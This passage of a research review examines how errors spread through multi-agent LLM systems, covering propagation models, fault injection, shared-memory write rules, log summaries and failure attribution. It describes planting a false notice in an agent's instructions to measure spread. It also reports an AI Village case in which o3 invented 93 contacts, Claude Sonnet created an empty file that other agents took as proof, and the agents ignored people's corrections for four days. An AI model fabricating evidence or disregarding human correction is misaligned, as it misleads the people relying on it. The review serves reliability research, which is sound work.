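Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, extend the same idea to a network. They follow a single false claim and write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that agent $i$ relies on it in round $t$:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product runs over the agents $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. The recovery rate $\delta$ replaces $c$, and the expression in square brackets replaces $p$, so the chance of going wrong now depends on how many neighbours are already wrong. If $\beta$, the chance that one message persuades its reader, is 0.3, one mistaken neighbour persuades agent $i$ 30% of the time and three do so 66% of the time. The 66% figure treats the three messages as independent attempts, which is doubtful because, as noted above, a model that rejects a claim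 once will probably reject it again.

While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if $\beta\rho(A)>\delta$. Here $A$ is the table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. If every agent reads $k$ others, $\rho(A)=k$. In a strictly one-way chain, $\rho(A)=0$, so the criterion predicts no growth even though an error can travel from one end to the other. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, and it is informative only where messages can loop back to earlier agents.

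To measure the spread, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the instructions of the first agent, then counted the agents that relied on it. In five of six widely used frameworks every agent ended up doing so, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the work. The fitted values show almost no recovery:

| Arrangement | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Agents relying on the claim at the end |
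|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Every agent with every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In the fully connected network, a single message was much less persuasive, but agents saw the claim so often that nearly all of them adopted it anyway.

This was an unusually favourable start for the error, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions, and one that relied on the notice was partly doing what it should. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final output in most settings. The main exception was the framework MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems, where the rate was 47%.

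The entry point also mattered in the two frameworks with a central hub. A claim that entered at the hub spread to every agent. One that entered at a worker reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, since the hub had to accept it before it could spread further. This suggests that orchestrated systems contain workers' mistakes fairly well, but not the orchestrator's own.

Xie and colleagues also built a program to remedy this by intercepting messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the program either checks it against outside evidence or forwards it with a warning label, depending on the setting.

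When errors were plainly worded, the program setting that used the fewest tokens kept the false claim out of the final output in 94 to 100% of runs, compared with 73 to 100% for self-review, in which agents reread their own messages before sending them. That setting used 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per usable answer as self-review. The strictest setting, which checks every uncertain claim, used about 4 to 5.5 times as many for roughly the same result. The program needed to block bad claims as well as detect them. In a test where almost every unprotected run ended with the false claim, a version that detected bad claims but let them through prevented this in only 3% of runs.

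The program would probably treat "the price is 0.18" as uncertain, because nothing in the record contradicts it. Only a new query to the tariff service would show which currency the price is in.

### REPA: measuring how each agent responds

Xie and colleagues give every agent in a system the same $\beta$ and $\delta$. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent separately, then calculate how the whole system will behave. They call their model REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

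They run each question twice with the same models, prompts and workflow, once clean and once with a planted error. An LLM observer compares the two runs at every agent. It scores how much the agent's input has changed and how much its output has changed, from 0 to 1, on four scales: factual errors, hallucination (unsupported claims), faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task. Two equations then describe agent $v$:

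$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}$$

The list $f_v$ contains everything that might carry the error to the agent: the planted error, if the agent receives it directly, and the changes in the outputs the agent reads. The matrix $A_v$ describes how much of this gets into the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how much of a change in that input shows up in the agent's output. Yu and colleagues estimate the two matrices separately by regression on the paired runs.

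To predict the final output they start with the measured size of the planted error and apply the matrices in the order in which the agents run. For two agents in a row, with the error entering at the first, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = M_2 A_2 M_1 A_1 z$$

where $z$ is the planted error. If the error can take several routes, the model adds up their contributions.

In an invented example with a single scale, the first agent receives the whole error ($A_1=1$) and passes on half of it ($M_1=0.5$). The second takes in 0.6 of whatever reaches it and also passes on half. An error of size 1 then reaches the end with size 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the second agent also receives the planted error directly, with the same weight of 0.6, that route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.45. The final error triples because of the second route, even though each agent takes in and passes on the same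 fractions as before.

Yu and colleagues tested six workflows with three Qwen models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Averaged over the workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that reads the shared input received a factual error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. The size of the drop also varied widely between workflows. With the oldest model, when all of those agents received the error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh where agents exchange messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback rounds.

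Shared exposure delivers more copies of the error and takes the correct version away from agents that could have used it to object, so the difference between the two conditions doesn't measure how much agents amplify each other's mistakes. The 2 to 4 points are closer to the case of one mistaken agent, but they come from question answering, where other agents often have the evidence or know the fact. In the energy report, no other agent has looked up the price, so a single mistake is more dangerous than this figure suggests.

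REPA predicted well which conditions would change the final output most. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.84 over the three models, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output. Part of that lead may come from extra information, because REPA uses the point where the error enters, while the direct regression fits one matrix to all entry points together. REPA was barely better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the direct regression.

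The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from three question-answering datasets and seven subject areas such as DNA and blockchain, with 150 questions each. The rank correlation averaged 0.81. The ordering was good for both DNA and photosynthesis, but the average error in size was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. REPA could help a designer decide which workflow to worry about, but it is of little use for estimating how bad the damage will be.

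REPA predicts a change in text, as judged by a language model. The clean run may itself be wrong, and a change that happens to correct it still counts as a response to the error. Yu and colleagues checked their observer, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was high for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and moderate for hallucination (0.60). But this check used a different scoring method from the one behind the 0.84. In that earlier method, the observer was given a description of the planted error and told not to use it as evidence, so it was not fully blind.

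The model can also be run backwards to find the source of a fault. For each agent, REPA takes the decline in its work and subtracts the part attributable to earlier agents. The agent with the largest remainder is the likely source. This method identified the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when looking only for local changes, and it reduced false positives from 23% to 5%. However, the fault was crude. Yu and colleagues had replaced the first agent's instructions so that it returned only a placeholder, and the observer checked for missing content. That check would not flag a wrong number such as 0.18, because no content is missing.

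In the repair test, one or two agents in each workflow were disabled, and each method could restore the original instructions of one. Accuracy was 17% with the faults, 31% after the agent chosen by REPA was restored, and 32% in the healthy system (the first two are midpoints of reported ranges). REPA needed a healthy run of the same question to choose the agent. This limits its use outside experiments, because a company that had a healthy run of its energy report would already have the answer.

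In a separate test closer to ordinary use, Yu and colleagues retrieved relevant documents for each question and gave them to one agent REPA selected. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens. The questions contained no planted errors, so the test shows the value of giving evidence to a well-chosen agent but reveals little about how agents recover from errors.

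### Chains in which agents revise the same answer

Errors can also become rarer along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents write about topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. Software split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (hallucinated), partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by using an LLM judge.

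Over 250 chains of two agents, the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Over 250 chains of three, it fell from 0.42 to 0.27. (The experimental plan also lists chains of five and seven agents and deliberately planted errors, but the paper gives no results for them.) Factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time, from 78.9% to 76.9% in the longer chains. The fate of individual claims from one agent to the next helps to explain how both could happen:

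| What the next agent did | Share of claims tracked |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept it | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

In terms of the two-state model, the repair rate is high. The table gives no value for $p$ because it has no row for entirely new false claims that an agent adds. Some of the improvement also comes from saying less, since an answer that drops a doubtful detail gets a better hallucination score even if the detail was true.

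The decline along the chain could also simply reflect a difference between models, because the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third in the main experiment. A smaller comparison with all six orders suggests that revision does help, since GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it wrote last (lower is better). But chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.26 to 0.27, so the choice of final model probably explains much of the decline in the main experiment.

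### Faults in messages, tools and model calls

An agent can do its own work correctly and still cause a wrong answer if its message arrives damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages in AutoGen workflows, or replaced them with old ones. They used 100 tasks, including web administration, online shopping and software repair, and 15,882 of the faults reached their targets. About 80% of the affected runs failed. The scoring was somewhat strict, because some tasks required supporting evidence, and a run without it counted as a failure even if its answer was right.

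Faults that damaged content were the hardest to notice. Among failures with complete records, 21% were silent, meaning the run continued without any immediate signal of trouble. The share was 76% when messages arrived with some of their evidence missing, because an incomplete message looks normal, and 26% when content was altered. Losing the final handover never caused a silent failure, because a missing message interrupts the work.

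In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to a final decision-maker. The Flat workflow adds a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. Flat succeeded in 53% of the runs with faults, compared with about 3% each for the sequential workflow and a hierarchical one with a supervisor. Nearly all of this advantage came from runs where the fault affected the final handover of evidence, after the worker had sent an intact copy by the direct route. When the fault occurred earlier, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

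Changing the model but keeping the workflow rescued only 0.2 to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the Flat workflow rescued 19 to 27%. A better model still cannot use evidence it never receives. A second route would not help with the energy report, though, because the price worker would send the same wrong number, 0.18, by both routes, and the decision-maker would receive two matching copies.

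A new observation can help an agent recover from missing information when copies of earlier information cannot. In the web administration tasks, agents look at a page, act and look again. Zhou and colleagues deleted an observation in the middle of this loop in 110 runs with one of the models. In 82 of those runs, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which the agent received no such table all failed.

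Zhou and colleagues then built this behaviour into the system. Before accepting a message, the receiving agent checked that the necessary evidence was present and consistent, and fetched it again if it wasn't. In one set of tests, this raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 56% to 100%. But in the sequential workflow, the full set of protections rescued all 18 runs in which only the first delivery was corrupted, and none of the 18 in which the new deliveries were corrupted too.

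The harm also depended on how the task used the information, so a single average for error propagation would hide large differences. In Flat, altered content caused 99.6% of shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Incomplete content caused 53% of shopping tasks and all of the software repairs to fail.

Other tools can plant faults in more places. Zhou and colleagues cite MAS-FIRE, which includes message faults in a broader classification of failures in multi-agent systems. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can cut messages short, return malformed tool results or make model calls fail. The program marks each planted fault in the execution trace.

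The published test covers only delays. It delayed one step by one second in ChatDev, a system in which agents design, write and test software. A delayed model call lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average and a delayed message by 59 seconds, but the medians were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs raise the averages. Some of the extra time may also be ordinary variation, because runs of the same task differ. A delay does not make an answer wrong, but the result suggests that a small disturbance can lead the agents to take different steps and make many more calls.

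### Why some chains reduce errors and others amplify them

An agent can correct a mistake if it has another way to check the fact. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the models had read about DNA and vaccines in training, so a false claim could conflict with what they had learned. No model has learned what a particular company paid for electricity in the third quarter of 2026. For facts like this, adding another agent makes correction more likely only if that agent queries the source or compares the number with something independent, such as the previous invoice.

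Whether an agent corrects an earlier mistake also depends on its job. Jamshidi and colleagues told each agent to improve the same answer, which invites corrections. In an orchestrated system, most workers use an earlier result as input to a different task. An agent that has to multiply price by consumption can do the multiplication correctly and still pass on an error in its inputs. Reid and colleagues describe a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

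More discussion helps if the better-informed agent is placed where it can persuade the others. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) put one stronger model in a network with six weaker ones that tended to give wrong answers. On a safety-assessment test, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 34% to 94% when the stronger model was at the centre of a star network. With a weaker model at the centre and the stronger one at the edge, it rose only from 23% to 34%. The models are old (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo), and the test had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the two models differed on them. Still, the pattern agrees with the hub results of Xie and colleagues and suggests that a central agent can spread a correction as effectively as an error.

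Agents are most likely to amplify an error when one of them turns a claim into what looks like independent evidence for it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Using different models did not prevent this. Four agents searched for the contacts for four days, although people repeatedly told them that the contacts did not exist.

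## What does sharing the execution history do to errors?

A shared execution log prevents some errors and makes others harder to catch. In run A of the energy report, the meter database rejected a badly formatted date, and any other worker that reads the log entry for that rejection can use the right format on its first call. In run B, the price worker would have known that the company wanted euros if the shared store had included the original request. But once the dollar price of 0.18 is in the log, every later agent can reuse it, and none has an obvious reason to query the tariff service again. The price entry remains after the price worker has finished, so it can mislead later agents that need a price, but it is also the best evidence for anyone who investigates the final figure.

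Suppose four workers need the price, and each query has a 5% chance of returning a wrong one. If each worker queries the service itself and their errors are independent, at least one has a wrong price in 19% of runs. All four are wrong in fewer than one run in 100,000, so comparing their results would almost always expose the mistake. If one worker makes the query and the others read its result, a wrong price occurs in only 5% of runs, but then all four workers have it. The average number of workers with a wrong price is 0.2 either way. Sharing saves three queries but removes the disagreement that could have revealed the error. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a false input did far more harm when all the agents received it.

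The errors are probably not independent. If the orchestrator left "euros" out of all four instructions, all four queries would return prices in dollars.

### What happens when only the sharing changes

Most studies of shared memory compare whole systems that differ in several ways. Few experiments change only which agents can read the memory or what can be written to it, and the two clearest date from late 2026.

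*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and private memory. The researchers gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store for intermediate results. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, for example, one agent could work out 34 and another 39, and both needed the product, 1,326. The instructions never mentioned other agents. With a shared store, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With private stores that worked the same way, no run succeeded in either version of the experiment.

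Neither agent could calculate the other's half, so some advantage was built in. It is more informative that agents readily used entries they had not written. Models differed widely in whether they wrote down intermediate results, and some never did. But when another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 runs. The entries had no author's name, so agents would probably have read a false one just as readily.

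### Who may write to the store

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the memory shared but changed the rule for writing to it. Six agents read invented sources, some false, and proposed claims over six rounds. The rule determined which claims entered the shared store, where all agents could read them. A separate model then answered a question using only the store. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, the most capable of the four models tested.

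| Condition for entering the store | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One supporting source and no contradiction | 67% | 53% |
| Approval by a language model | 47% | 44% |
| Two supporting sources that are not near-copies | 25% | 11% |
| A recent, authoritative source and no contradiction | 12% | 35% |

In these tests, a single agent that approved all writes, as an orchestrator might, blocked true claims about as often as false ones. Requiring an authoritative source worked best. With that rule, the final reader gave the false answer in 6 to 9% of tests across the four models, compared with 32 to 47% when every claim entered the store. However, the rule depends on accurate source labels. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as an official document, the reader repeated it 70% of the time.

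The dollar price would pass this rule too, because the tariff service is the authoritative source for electricity prices. Requiring two sources could stop it if the second were something like an invoice in euros, not another query to the same service. An approving agent would have a fair chance of catching the error only if it was given the original request and the parameters of the call.

Another option is to check each new entry against the text it came from. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses the example of a memory that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source gives 2012. Comparing the memory with the source reveals the error, but filtering for relevance or recency does not, because the false memory is as relevant and recent as the true one. This check would catch a worker that copied 0.18 as 0.81, but not the error in run B, where the service itself returned 0.18. Li and colleagues had this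 problem with A-MemGuard, a published consistency check that blocked at most 18% of false claims because the sources themselves supported them.

When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the final reader repeated the claim in 97 to 99% of tests. The reader had little reason to doubt it, because the facts were invented and it had no other source. An agent that writes up a company's electricity costs from the log has similarly little to check them against. When the store held exactly one false entry and one true one, 15% of answers gave only the false value and another 29% gave both. With three or more false entries and one true one, the share giving only a false value rose to 42%.

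Li and colleagues also let the agents write to the store but not read it. With Claude Opus 5, the agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run, down from 8.3, but the number of false entries in the whole experiment hardly changed, from 28 to 27. The agents had mostly been repeating one another. Repetition had no effect on what entered the store because this experiment admitted every claim. Repetition could matter more under a rule that counts supporters, but they did not test such a rule.

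### Who reads what

The orchestrator and the workers need different parts of the history. Han, Couturier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LEGOMem* on 152 office tasks involving documents, calendars and email. A language model condensed 93 earlier successful runs into overall plans for the orchestrator and descriptions of single subtasks for the workers. For each new task, the system retrieved the most similar of these records.

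| Who received records | Tasks solved, GPT-4o in all roles | Tasks solved, GPT-4o-mini as workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Workers | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Orchestrator | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| Both | 58.4% | 48.0% |

Records helped the orchestrator more than the workers, probably because a good plan leaves out subtasks that the workers cannot complete. With GPT-4o in all roles, records also reduced the share of failed steps on the hardest tasks from 27.5% to 22.5%. In the energy report, the orchestrator might use a record of last quarter's plan to see that it should specify euros, and the price worker might use a record of the corresponding tool call to see how to request them. The models are old, though, and because all the records came from successful runs, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a record contains a mistake.

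*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) takes selective reading much further. Several workers attempt the same problem, and only the orchestrator keeps the history of all the attempts. A new worker receives the problem and one instruction, such as an approach to try. To reconcile conflicting answers, the orchestrator sends a few it has selected to another worker. A verifier receives only the problem and the proposed answer, so a persuasive but faulty derivation cannot mislead it.

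On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, ODSA scored 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points higher than a single call to the same model, but cost roughly 10 to 20 times as much. For the same money, a simpler method that generates several answers and has the model write a new one from them gained 7.4 points, averaged over this test and a programming benchmark, compared with 9.0 for ODSA. Removing the verifier lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points with two models and raised it by 3 with the third, differences small enough to be chance. Meng and Zhang did not test a version in which every worker could read the whole history, so it is unclear how much restricting access contributes.

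Withholding history can also remove the clue that a checker needs. A verifier that received only the request and the answer "360,000 euros" could not tell that a dollar price was involved. It could catch the error by querying the tariff service itself, but not by reasoning about the answer alone.

### Verbatim logs and summaries

The full entry for the price worker's call lists its parameters, and a careful reader could notice that they include no currency. A summary such as "average price: 0.18 per kilowatt-hour" removes that clue. ODSA's summarizer partly addresses this problem by condensing a worker's reasoning into numbered steps and marking unsupported claims instead of supplying a justification for them. A similar summary of run B would read "0.18 per kilowatt-hour, currency not stated", which separates the known number from the guess about its currency. Meng and Zhang acknowledge that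 their summaries can still lose detail.

Summaries also have advantages. Han and colleagues compared their structured records with Synapse, which gives agents complete transcripts of earlier successful runs. With GPT-4o, the two methods solved 58.4% and 58.1% of tasks. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini in every role, the structured records solved 38.2% and Synapse 32.2%. *Rosetta Memory* (2026), a study of passing memories between different models, likewise reports that storing raw evidence instead of processed entries weakened most results. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), a study of memory shared between users, it helped to condense each user's experience before sharing it and to let the system edit or delete old entries.

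The advantage of exact wording is clearest when a later task depends on a detail that nobody could guess. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested a coding agent over several sessions. In an early session, a reviewer might say that all future exports must contain a particular marker. The instructions for a later task do not mention the marker, but the agent passes only if it reproduces the marker exactly.

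| Memory | Runs passed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Verbatim log of events | 82 |
| Singh's own system, combining raw records with sorted notes | 83 |
| Mem0, a hosted memory service, set to store text literally | 97 |

All three kinds of memory clearly beat having none, which is expected on tasks designed to require memory. The benchmark does not establish a ranking among the three, because the gap between 82 and 97 depended on the choice of statistical analysis, and Singh does not treat it as confirmed. It also doesn't show whether summaries are better than verbatim records, because this configuration of Mem0 stored the original text. DreamBench-SWE tests memory from one session to the next, so it is only indirect evidence about several agents sharing a log during one task.

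A system can keep both forms. Singh's system, for example, never deletes the raw records behind its notes. In the energy report, most agents could read a short entry for the price, and any agent that needed to check it could follow a link to the full tool call.

### Source, time and validity

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, treat every write to shared memory as a record with five parts: the agent that made it, the content, the group of agents allowed to read it, its place in time and its provenance, meaning where it came from. An entry can also name an older entry that it replaces. With such fields, the price and its later correction might look like this:

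| Field | Original entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Average price is 0.18 per kilowatt-hour | Average price is 0.15 per kilowatt-hour |
| Currency | Not stated | Euros |
| Kind of statement | Tool result | Tool result |
| Source | `get_tariff`, no currency specified | `get_tariff`, currency: EUR |
| Retrieved | 5 October 2026, 09:10 | 5 October 2026, 09:40 |
| Valid for | July to September 2026 | July to September 2026 |
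| Replaces | – | Original entry |

Ordinary software can use the fields, although they do not make 0.18 any more accurate. It could compare the currency field with the request and stop step 3 if the field is blank or does not match. It could also check the validity field to prevent next quarter's report from reusing this quarter's price.

Margalit and colleagues tested these ideas on MemClaw, a memory service that belongs to the company where several of them work. In one test, they created 50 chains of entries, each four levels deep, with each entry derived from the one before. They could trace every chain back and identify the right author at each level. They did not compare MemClaw with a competing system.

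They also found a flaw that would matter in run B. The service rejects a new entry if it closely resembles an existing one. A correction usually resembles the entry it corrects, as the two prices in the table show, so the filter could discard it before the software checks for contradictions. Only the original 0.18 would remain, and no reader would know that another agent had disputed it.

### Old copies and simultaneous writes

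A correction to the store does not reach agents that have already read it unless they read it again. If step 3 reads the dollar price at 09:30 and the correction arrives at 09:40, the log will contain the right price while the report still gives 360,000 euros. Checking the store again before finishing would help, but agents do not reliably do this without being told to. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment. The agents checked the store once, when it was still empty, and did not check it again.

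Agents can also overwrite each other's results when they write at nearly the same time. In one run of that experiment, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name `eighth_term`. The first wrote 52, and five seconds later the second replaced it with 77. When the first agent read the entry back, it recognized that 77 was wrong and submitted 52, because it had just calculated the answer. But if two agents saved a dollar price and a euro price under the name `price`, an agent reading the entry later would see only the last one saved, with no sign that the other had existed.

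An append-only log would keep both prices, but each reader would then have to choose between them. Databases often handle this problem with version numbers, which let a program change an entry only if nobody else has changed it since the program last read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes such conflicts as a familiar problem in systems that keep several copies of the same data.

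Giving each agent more history may not solve timing problems. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents acted simultaneously and competed for shared resources. They deadlocked, with every agent waiting for another, in 90% of runs without memory and in 80 to 90% when each could see its last three or five steps. Each memory setting had only 20 runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Long logs

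A log may contain the right information and still be too long to use well. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists studies in which models did worse on the same task when the input was longer, when irrelevant sentences surrounded the important ones, or when the important passage was poorly placed. Length alone can reduce accuracy, which fell even when the added text was blank space.

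One reason may be that models check their work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional context shortened models' reasoning and made them less likely to start checking themselves. Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but it worked better without the extra context. An agent is less likely to examine the entry with the missing currency in a log of several hundred entries than in a log of four, even though the omission is equally visible in both. This is another reason to give each agent a selected view.

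### Earlier mistakes in the context

Old mistakes in the history can cause new ones. In the two-state model, a correct state has the same chance of going wrong at every step. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy gets worse as the task proceeds.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a longer history, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 turns with a clean history, but past errors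 still made them less accurate. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason through a problem before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The score counted an addition as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total, so the models kept their accuracy without repairing the earlier mistakes.

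Reasoning does not protect a model when its context contains a failed attempt at the problem it is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each one before writing their own. The table shows scores averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt in context | Change in points |
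|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | −13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | −15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | −33.2 |

The strongest models lost little, and models released since then may lose even less. The smaller open models lost a lot, including one from the Qwen3 family that had resisted self-conditioning. This is probably because a wrong total from an earlier turn is easy to ignore when the next task is to add a new number, while a wrong solution to the same problem suggests a way to proceed. On a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong attempt than solutions they wrote from scratch were.

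A "failed" status field would not be enough to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues told the open models that the attempt was wrong, and accuracy still fell on most of the benchmarks. Rewriting or filtering the failed attempt before the model read it recovered only some of the lost performance. For a rejected tool call like the one in run A, the next worker may need only the bad parameter and the error message, not the reasoning behind the call.

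## Can the step that caused a failure be found in the log?

In a standard test, one of the strongest 2026 methods that rely on the log alone finds the step that caused the failure in about half of the cases, and in 17% of the cases with the longest logs. Changing a step and rerunning the system from there is a better test of a diagnosis, but many logs leave out the information this requires.

### Where a failure appears and where it begins

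Suppose an accountant compares the report from run B with the supplier's invoice and finds 300,000 euros instead of 360,000. The failure becomes visible only after step 4. A reader looking for the first false statement in the log would blame the agent that wrote the report, although it only added a euro sign to a number it had received.

An ordinary program often stops with an error message close to the fault, but an agent can continue with a wrong result. The consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026), and the agent that does the damage may not be the one that made the decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of an agent that issues a refund it should have refused, where the step that pays the money is usually not the one that decided to pay it.

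Finding the agent and step responsible is called failure attribution. Most researchers define the decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take a failed run with steps $1,\dots,T$. Replace step $t$ with a correct version, keep everything before it, and let the later steps respond to the change. If $Y(t)=1$ means that this altered run succeeds, the decisive error is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{step } t \text{ is wrong and } Y(t)=1\,\}$$

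In words, it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The definition gives the following picture of run B:

| Step | What happened | What a correct step would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The orchestrator left "euros" out of the instruction | The price worker would probably have asked for euros |
| 2 | The price worker named no currency | The service would have returned 0.15 |
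| 3 | An agent multiplied the two numbers | Nothing, because the multiplication was right |
| 4 | An agent added a euro sign | It could have checked the currency first |

The run could have been saved at step 0, 2 or 4, and the rule selects step 0 because it comes first. But a reader could reasonably call the orchestrator's instruction incomplete rather than wrong, and choose step 2. For such cases, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a diagnosis method, tells its model to prefer the first step at which an agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still introduced the error. That points to step 0, because the orchestrator had seen the request for euros and the price worker had not.

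### Runs with more than one cause

The definition fails when two independent mistakes each make the result wrong. Suppose the consumption worker in run B had also fetched the wrong months and returned 1,900,000 kilowatt-hours instead of 2,000,000. Correcting only the price gives 285,000 euros, and correcting only the consumption gives 360,000. Both totals are wrong, so no single correction fixes the run and $t^*$ does not exist.

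Shah deals with this by dividing the blame among the mistakes using Shapley values, from game theory. The method considers every order in which the mistakes could be corrected and averages how much each correction adds to the chance of success. In the example, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success, so each mistake receives half of the blame. In an artificial test with two interacting steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the interacting steps, where the correct total was 0.91, and almost nothing to the irrelevant one. Shah tested the method only on artificial models like this one, where the correct division was known in advance.

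A run can fail even when no agent is at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) lists ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken software environments as other causes. A system that always blames an agent would misdiagnose these failures, and developers who trained agents on its diagnoses would be correcting behaviour that was right. The paper's system, AutoTriage, lets the model investigating a failure run code and tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

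### MAST: what kinds of failure occur

It is easier to say what kind of failure a run contains than to find the step that caused it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the best-known classification, MAST, from 150 execution traces of five multi-agent frameworks, with six experts. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes | Share of labels |
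|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | About 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning | About 32% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | About 24% |

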